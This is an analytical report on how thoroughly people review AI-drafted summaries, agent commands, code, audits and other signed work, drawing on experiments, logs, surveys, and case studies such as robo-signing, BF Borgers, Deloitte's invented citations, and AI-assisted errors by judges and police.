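Reviewers' own skills may also decline as they use AI routinely. In one study, doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI became routine at their clinics. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not proof, because the study only compared the periods before and after. If the effect is real, people who mainly approve AI summaries may slowly get worse at noticing errors in them.

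### Are the planted errors realistic?

The experiments planted errors at high rates. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases had faulty advice, and the heart-sound system ended up wrong every time. Such rates are reasonable for testing whether people notice a breakdown, but we can learn little from the results about ordinary use of a working system.

The 22 per cent in the patient-message simulation was more realistic, at least for the models of the time. Six cancer specialists at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, judged GPT-4's answers to 100 invented patient questions. They considered 58.3 per cent fit to send without editing and 82.1 per cent safe, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham*. That leaves about 18 per cent that they did not consider safe as written.

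The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and their drafts should contain fewer obvious errors, but errors haven't disappeared. In July 2026, researchers who had run a large study of a patient portal reported that mistakes and unnecessary detail in AI drafts could give doctors more editing to do, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Hospitals also don't always use the newest model.

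Better models could make reviewers either worse or better at catching the errors that remain. If people relax as a system becomes more reliable, detection rates measured with one error in five drafts will be too high for a system that makes one error in 50. The remaining errors may also be subtler than a misspelled medicine. But a reviewer who sees fewer errors has more time to look into each suspicious claim, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

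If the share of summaries that are faulty falls from 20 in 100 to two in 100, and reviewers catch a tenth of the faulty ones instead of a third, the number approved despite being faulty falls from about 13 in 100 to fewer than two. Readers are much better off, but reviewers go from stopping one faulty summary for every 15 summaries they read to one for every 500. At an hour per summary, that is 500 hours of reading for each faulty summary stopped. That much time might be worth spending on summaries a hospital uses to set doses of blood thinners, but hardly on the minutes of a weekly meeting.

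## Records and surveys of how review is done at work

At work, unlike in an experiment, people usually don't know in advance which items contain errors. Evidence about everyday review comes from computer logs, inspections of finished work, and surveys in which people describe their own habits.

### Denials signed in about a second

The best-known record of very fast sign-off predates today's AI agents. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. For each billed test or procedure, Cigna's software checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses that Cigna thought justified it. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software passed the claim to a Cigna doctor, who signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds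 on each, or roughly 100 hours altogether. One doctor signed 121,000 of the denials.

Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the insurer's doctors denied claims without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a doctor who approved the software's output without reviewing it would find it hard to comply.

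Cigna denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described the system, PxDx, as simple software that matches codes, not AI, and said it speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap tests. It added that patients aren't denied care, because the review happens after treatment. These points bear on how much harm the system does, but they don't explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

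According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had broken state rules on thorough and fair review. Their complaint gives the same figure of 1.2 seconds, so it probably isn't independent evidence. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed.

A doctor can't examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the speed doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said it simply gave Cigna a cheap way to find claims it was entitled to refuse. Appeals don't show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One physician who appealed over a $350 bill for a vitamin D test lost at Cigna and won only when an outside doctor read his records. To find out how typical his case was, someone would have had to review a random sample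 of the files.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the work plans that the agent presents for approval.

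A plan is more like an AI summary than a one-line command is, because it takes some reading and the user already has an idea of what it should contain. The 39 per cent figure is therefore mildly encouraging for summaries, although a user may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

The 97 per cent figure is also limited to the prompts that users still see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point skipped the prompts altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

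New users let an AI agent run without asking for any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which a count of approvals would not show.

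### Telling rubber-stamping from justified approval

Approving 97 per cent of requests is exactly right if 97 per cent of them are fine. Suppose three people each review 1,000 AI summaries:

| Approver | Faulty summaries received | Faulty summaries rejected | Good summaries rejected | Approval rate | Faulty summaries approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
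| Catches a few of many faults | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 170 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 29 |

The approval log is identical in all three cases, so the approvers' employer can't tell them apart without knowing roughly how many summaries were faulty.

Re-checking a sample is one way to estimate what share of faulty summaries an approver catches. Suppose an approver passes 970 of 1,000 summaries. A second person, who doesn't know the approver's findings, thoroughly checks 100 of the 970, chosen at random, and finds five with material errors. That suggests about 49 of the approved summaries are faulty. The second person also checks the 30 rejected summaries and agrees that 20 were faulty. The approver has therefore caught about 20 of 69 faulty summaries, or 29 per cent. Because the sample contained only five faulty summaries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about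 15 to 56 per cent.

If errors are rarer, the second person has to check many more summaries to learn anything useful, so planting known errors usually takes less work.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

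Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of all commands, which is much more worrying given that testers approved about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the two groups are comparable, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. If ten in every 1,000 commands were dangerous before review, about nine in every 1,000 approved commands still would be.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was announcing an automatic check to replace the prompts. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

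### How people review AI-written code

Programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades, and open-source projects keep a public record of these reviews. A programmer or an AI agent submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and someone responsible for the project accepts ("merges") or rejects it. Merging is a sign-off, because the record names the person who merged the changes.

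Reviewers seem slightly stricter with agents than with people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of pull requests written with an agent and 91.0 per cent of those written by people. In both groups, projects merged most requests without revision. Many of the rejections were unrelated to code quality; for example, another developer might already have made the change.

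Acceptance varies widely with the agent that wrote the code. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), a study of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, projects merged 82.6 per cent of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0 per cent of those from GitHub's Copilot. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Quick acceptance could mean that Codex wrote better code, that people gave it easier tasks, or that its users hardly checked the code.

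Whether a change is accepted also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to make software run faster. Projects that had previously merged at most 40 per cent of agents' pull requests accepted 33 per cent of these changes, while projects that had merged more than 90 per cent accepted 84 per cent. In the projects that took nearly everything agents submitted, 97 per cent of the merged Codex changes had no third-party review. Some of these projects may have been good at choosing suitable tasks for agents, but a project's acceptance of a change is still hard to interpret without knowing what else it accepts.

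Researchers disagree about whether review of agents' code is getting weaker. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Pull requests also waited much longer for review. Yu thinks the reviewers were getting used to agents' work while their workload grew.

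Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and coding agents were improving quickly at the time. Yu controlled for the date and the size of the pull requests, but this explanation is hard to rule out without re-checking the approved code.

By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones.

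For 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Under auditors' independence rules, the developer would count as the author.

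Yu's results and those of Agarwal and colleagues could both be right if more pull requests now get a review but each review is shallower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some support for this from open-source projects in AI research and development. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for code with signs of AI use and to 46 per cent for other code.

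Regular contributors were also submitting more code, by a median of 183 per cent, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. The drop in comments on code without signs of AI use suggests that workload matters as well as trust in AI, although some of that code probably came from AI tools that left no trace.

### Drafts that doctors don't use

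*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In trials with real patients, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use, unlike people who click through permission prompts. The drafts tended to be longer than the doctors' own replies. Measurements of time saved were inconsistent, though many doctors felt that the drafts lightened their load.

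This is good evidence against the idea that people accept whatever a machine gives them. Part of the difference may be how easy it is to say no. A doctor who ignores a draft writes the reply as usual, but a user who refuses a command stops the work they wanted done. Rejecting an AI summary of 60 documents is probably more like refusing the command, because the person may then have to read the documents.

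The simulation with 20 doctors showed that frequent editing doesn't prove that doctors catch the errors that matter, either. They may be shortening a long message or making it sound more like themselves. A useful log would separate factual edits from stylistic ones, then compare the factual edits with the patient's record.

### How often signed audits lack evidence

Audits provide better evidence about the work behind a signature, because PCAOB inspectors examine the audit files. Their most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or on the company's controls over financial reporting without enough suitable evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits in this category at the six largest firms in the United States.

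| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The 2025 inspections covered 312 audits at these firms, mostly of accounts for 2024. Of these audits, 13 per cent lacked sufficient evidence, down from 26 per cent a year earlier, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession. The rate is higher when smaller firms are included. The PCAOB put it at 39 per cent across all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Inspectors review audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and found faults in 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*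 (2026).

These percentages don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits they think are likely to have problems. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 of them for risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. All three audits with insufficient evidence were among the 48 chosen for risk.

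None of the 24 Deloitte audits that inspectors chose at random in 2024 and 2025 fell into the category. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because 24 clean results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, usually the most difficult part, so they could miss a deficiency elsewhere.

An audit without enough evidence can still reach the right conclusion. In one of the three Deloitte cases, the firm had not tested any controls over the prices a company used to record some of its revenue, and had used too small a sample in some other tests. The company's revenue figure may still have been correct. The PCAOB says it often can't tell, because its inspectors see the auditor's file and not the company's books. The inspectors identified no incorrect opinion at Deloitte. Across all six firms, the Center for Audit Quality reports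 only one inspected audit connected with a restatement (a correction of published accounts).

An approver who checks three of a summary's 120 claims and passes the whole text is in a similar position. The summary may be accurate, but the approver hasn't checked enough of it to know. Somebody else could discover that only if the approver had recorded which claims they checked. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated text doesn't require publishers to keep such a record.

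The rate for the four largest firms together improved suddenly in 2025, falling from 20 to 8 per cent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that this happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. The writer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 14 or 17 per cent, and suspects that inspections became more lenient after the SEC replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

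The writer concedes that this explanation is speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The PCAOB warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year, since it looks at a different mix of audits each time. A company that re-checked its approvers' work would have the same difficulty interpreting a fall in faulty approvals, because the approvers might have improved or the people re-checking them might have become less strict.

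### What people say about their own checking

Most approvals of AI text leave no detailed log and no file that an inspector could open, so researchers ask people what they do. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital and its medical university. They analysed answers from 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to help write clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries.

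On average, these 56 people said they checked 70 per cent of the AI's output line by line before adding it to a patient's record. Sixty-four per cent had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. People who trusted AI more tended to check less of its output, though the correlation was modest. The survey can't show which came first. Trust may make people check less, but checking less may also preserve trust because people see fewer errors.

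The true share of documents checked is probably lower than 70 per cent. Clinicians know they are supposed to check what goes into a patient's record, so they have a reason to overstate how much they check, even in an anonymous survey. Few people could accurately recall what fraction of several months' letters they had read line by line. Only 145 of the 315 people invited returned the questionnaire, and those embarrassed about their habits may have been less willing to respond.

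The 64 per cent is probably also too low, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Someone who reads a letter "line by line" may not compare it with the patient's notes.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, ran a much larger survey across many industries, questioning more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

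The 66 per cent includes people who did this once and people who do it every day, and it covers trivial emails as well as important reports. People also differ on what counts as evaluating an answer. One person may count a quick check that it sounds sensible, while another may count only a comparison with the source. Employees have good reason to understate careless habits, so the true figure could be higher. The figure for mistakes could be too low or too high, because people don't know about the errors they missed and may blame AI for some of their own.

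### Where logs, inspections and surveys agree

All three kinds of evidence show people signing off on work that they, or their firms, haven't checked enough. Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each denial, inspectors found too little evidence behind one in eight of the audits they examined at the largest firms, and hospital staff said they left almost a third of AI output without a full check. These numbers measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged into a general rate of rubber-stamping.

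These sources also show that the amount of checking varies greatly between settings. The same kind of user approves nearly every command but rejects two plans in five, and inspectors found unsupported opinions about seven times as often at BDO as at Deloitte. So a reader who knows only that someone approved an AI summary knows very little about how well that person checked it. The approver's record on re-checked summaries or planted errors would be much more informative.

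The evidence is less consistent on whether people check less as they get used to a system. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant during a session, Yu's reviewers commented less over several months, and the Romanian staff who trusted AI most checked it least. But projects on GitHub became much less likely to merge agents' code without any human review, and the largest audit firms have improved for several years under annual inspections, although the latest drop in deficiencies is implausibly large. Familiarity may well make reviewers careless, but workplaces can change their habits, and inspections may help if the inspectors stay strict.

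## Cases in which signed work had not been properly checked

Some failed sign-offs lead to a public inquiry, a regulator's order or a letter of explanation, which can show what the signer did. Five well-documented examples range from American mortgage companies in 2008 to an English police force in 2025. Generative AI had no known part in the first two, so it can't be the only reason people sign things they haven't checked.

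### Sworn statements about mortgages

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a house. An employee of the servicer, the company that handled the mortgage, often signed an affidavit swearing that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. The signer generally also swore to having personally reviewed the borrower's account. Courts routinely decided these cases from written documents, without a trial, so they relied heavily on the affidavits.

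Anderson (2012), in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*, describes how five large mortgage servicers produced foreclosure documents between October 2008 and September 2010. Signers at Wells Fargo handled hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Some employees held the title of vice president solely so that they could sign. Notaries were supposed to watch each person sign, but some at Wells Fargo admitted to notarising documents that nobody had signed yet.

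The head of the foreclosure team at another servicer, Ally Financial, signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without looking at the supporting records, according to *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (Buck, 2012). Signing 400 in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. He testified to this in December 2009 and June 2010, in foreclosure lawsuits in Florida and Maine. Ally suspended evictions in 23 jurisdictions in September 2010.

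The five servicers agreed in 2012 to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. More than $20 billion of that was meant for borrower relief, such as reducing what borrowers owed. The government's mortgage insurance fund had paid the servicers more than $4.1 billion on 34,357 properties that had gone through the flawed process.

Many of the affidavits were probably correct, but the signers had no way of telling which. Bank examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 servicers for the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS. The borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers had the documents they needed to foreclose. But the examiners found some foreclosures that should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping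 up with a trial repayment plan. Anderson reports that at two of the five servicers, some of the debts were unsupported or the amounts were wrong.

### An audit firm that copied its old files

BF Borgers was a Colorado audit firm owned by Benjamin Borgers. Between January 2021 and June 2023, more than 1,500 SEC filings included its audits of annual accounts or reviews of interim ones. In more than 500 of these filings, the firm's audit report stated that its work met PCAOB standards. Readers could therefore assume that the firm had planned each audit and that a second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, had approved it, as is required before a firm may issue an audit report.

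The SEC (2024) found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, had copied the working papers from a client's previous audit or review, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that they also showed separate approvals by the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer, but one employee had entered all three within seconds. No quality reviewer had approved the work behind at least 1,625 filings and other disclosures, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 1,039 were quarterly filings, where the accountant gives only limited assurance.

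PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in every BF Borgers audit they examined in 2021 and 2022. They also noted that the firm had grown from 80 listed clients to 168 without a matching increase in partners, and that one partner was responsible for 147 audits. If that partner worked 2,000 hours a year solely on those audits, each would have received less than 14 hours of the partner's time. The firm still worked for listed companies until May 2024, when the SEC charged it and its owner with fraud.

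BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Their clients had to hire new auditors. The SEC (2024) later gave some of those companies extra time to file their quarterly reports.

### Invented references in a Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for an "independent assurance review" of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Deloitte issued a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report in July. The department said it had expected the highest level of quality assurance. By citing works in the report's footnotes, Deloitte also implied that those works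 existed and supported the text.

In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that just before publication its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and somebody did review it, but the review corrected some errors and missed others.

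In its letter, Deloitte calls both jobs "publishing related tasks" and says that the team shortened the case summary "for formatting purposes". This may help explain the failure, because a reviewer who thinks of the job as formatting will probably check the punctuation and not the accuracy of the text. A shortened summary and a footnote completed by an AI tool are both derived content, since each makes a statement that nobody has yet checked.

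Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors, and the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about them on 22 August 2025. The department has released correspondence that contains the journalist's questions and letters from a deputy secretary (Rishniw, 2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had used the article to justify a principle of software design, whereas Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. The court case was real and the errors were in the summary of it, although Storyboard18 describes the case as fabricated.

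Rishniw asked Deloitte to return its final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract price. Storyboard18 reported that Deloitte would repay the government. Rishniw also objected that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected report in September. Deloitte said the changes didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the AI tools apparently caused the errors after the analysis was finished, but the department had to rely on Deloitte's assurance. The September version also needed correcting, and a new version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

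### Draft orders from two federal judges

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. Three weeks later, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Parties must obey a judge's order, and they assume the judge has considered the law and the facts it cites.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix opinion, against an unwritten chambers policy. In a similar letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the restraining order. Both judges said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but that in each case an early draft had gone out by mistake before any of that review.

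If so, the errors went uncaught because the reviewers never read the orders. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the two people with the most reason to prefer it. Their letters may also not be fully independent accounts, since both judges write of their order, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed."

Lawyers in the two cases found the errors. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals listing what the defence lawyers had reported: statements the defendants said they never made, quotations that were not in the cited decisions, and cases whose outcomes the judge had misstated. Between them, the two orders also misquoted state law and referred to people unconnected to the case, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

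Wingate replaced his order after three days. Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion after about three weeks and wrote that the withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm. The parties still had to rely on their own lawyers to check the judges' work. Each judge said he had dealt with the staff member involved.

In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final draft. This should catch invented quotations, but it won't by itself stop somebody from posting the wrong file, which is what both judges say went wrong. To prevent that, the person posting an order would need to confirm that it is the version the judge approved, for example by comparing file fingerprints.

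### A police report on football supporters

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group, which considers safety at public events, to keep Maccabi's supporters away. The group agreed on 16 October. After public criticism, its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider on 24 October.

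*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), describes a report to one such group that a senior officer wrote with approval "from the most senior level of the force". The group's chair had asked for information robust enough for the weight people might put on it. Members would naturally have assumed that the force's intelligence staff had validated the contents, but some of the material had bypassed those staff, and the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

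Cooke lists eight inaccuracies. The best known is a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. A police interviewee told inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Most of the others distorted real events around a match in Amsterdam in 2024:

| The police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers on duty | Dutch police said 1,200, and that 5,000 was the figure for a match in Paris |
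| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| "Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |

It isn't clear how many of these errors came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that some key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query. But the chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption". Cooke blames confirmation bias, meaning that the force gave too much weight to evidence that Maccabi's fans were dangerous. The force also played down intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and its evidence to the group concentrated on the risk from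 the visitors.

*The Sunday Times* exposed the problem in November by putting the report's claims to the Dutch police, who didn't recognise some of them. Guildford then twice told MPs that AI was not involved, first blaming "social media scraping" and then a Google search. He corrected this in writing on 12 January 2026. The MPs concluded that he had not misled them on purpose, since nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The force had not yet authorised staff to use AI and had not cross-checked the information, according to a Commons statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

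Maccabi's supporters missed the match. The written report can't have caused the original ban, because the group had already decided on it. But some of the same errors had appeared in a police letter of 10 October, and Cooke thinks those errors influenced the commanders' recommendation. The affair also damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community.

Guildford has since left the force. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure that anyone scrutinised the report properly. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. In September, after a wider inspection prompted by the ban, the inspectorate called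 on the government to review safety arrangements at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

### Would a limited check have been enough?

| Case | Assertions that failed | Would more work at the limited level have caught it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-signing | Support, and sometimes completeness | It would have exposed the practice, but not every bad affidavit | Missing time, which the servicers had little incentive to provide |
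| BF Borgers | Support, and version, since old papers passed as new | Yes, but the owner had ordered staff to fake the work | Missing incentive |
| Deloitte | Support and attribution | Probably | Misplaced trust in a machine |
| Federal judges | Version, then support and attribution | Only if someone had checked the text that went out | Misplaced trust in a subordinate and a machine |
| West Midlands Police | Support, completeness, attribution and source reliability | Yes, for most of the errors | Misplaced trust in subordinates and a machine, plus confirmation bias |

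A modest check would have taken the least work in the Deloitte case. Even if the report had 200 references, spending two minutes looking up each one would have taken less than seven hours, very little on a A$440,000 contract, and would have exposed the invented books. Finding out that Carney's article didn't support Deloitte's point would have taken longer, because somebody would have had to read it.

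The West Midlands report contradicted the force's earlier letter. The police told the safety group in the letter of 10 October that 2,000 Dutch officers had been on duty, but gave the number as 5,000 in the report two weeks later. An approver who compared the two documents would have had reason to doubt the report, and would have had to investigate further even under limited assurance. The force had already reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims.

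The affidavits are different, because in each one the signer swore to the facts about one borrower. Checking 50 of 400 affidavits would not have made the other 350 oaths true, but it would have shown the bank that its signers didn't know what they were swearing to. The HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) found that nobody had verified the facts in any of the affidavits in a sample of 21 Wells Fargo loans.

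BF Borgers invented checks it had not done and could have invented extra ones just as easily, so requiring more checking would not have helped. Only someone outside the firm could have solved the problem, but the inspectors who found its audits deficient did not stop it from signing more audit reports.

### Time, incentive and trust

Poor incentives often cause a shortage of time. The regulators found that servicers had too few staff to cope with the rise in foreclosures, but the servicers could have hired more or foreclosed more slowly. BF Borgers didn't have to accept 88 more clients. In both cases, the people who set the workload gained from the volume, while much of the harm from a bad signature fell on borrowers or investors.

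In the three AI cases, misplaced trust seems to have mattered more than lack of time. The Deloitte team trusted its tools to finish the footnotes, and the judges and the police chief relied on staff who had used AI. Neals wrote that the intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT, and Guildford said he had not known about Copilot. A senior person may reasonably trust a clerk's research because they know how the clerk works, but that knowledge is out of date once the clerk starts using ChatGPT. Approvers therefore need to know which passages AI helped to write before they can decide how closely to read them. Banning AI doesn't give them this information. Neals's chambers had a ban, and it may have given the intern a reason to keep quiet.

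Confirmation bias is a separate problem that more time might not have fixed. The West Midlands officers had several weeks and access to the Dutch reports. An approver who already agrees with a summary's conclusion will find it hard to notice that the evidence is too neat. Asking someone who disagrees to read the summary would probably help more than asking the same approver to read it twice.

### Failures that nobody notices

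Outsiders exposed the errors in all three AI cases: an academic, opposing lawyers, and foreign police officers contacted by a newspaper. This doesn't show that internal reviewers never catch errors, because when a reviewer finds a citation to an invented book before publication, somebody deletes the footnote and no inquiry follows.

The same selection affects which errors become known. Anybody can search for a book or a football match and find that it doesn't exist, but a reader can't search for a finding that a summary left out. Invented facts are therefore probably overrepresented among public failures compared with omissions.

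The five cases also cannot show how often signed work is unchecked, or whether AI has made this more common, because they leave out the reports and court orders that people signed properly in the same period, or signed carelessly without consequence. The bank regulators had this difficulty even with 2,800 files. Examiners had picked the files partly because of complaints, location and their own judgement, and the regulators said they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead. They ordered each servicer to hire an independent firm to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. An organisation that discovers one badly checked AI summary has a similar choice. It can correct only that summary, or it can also re-check a random sample of the approver's other work to find out whether the failure was unusual.
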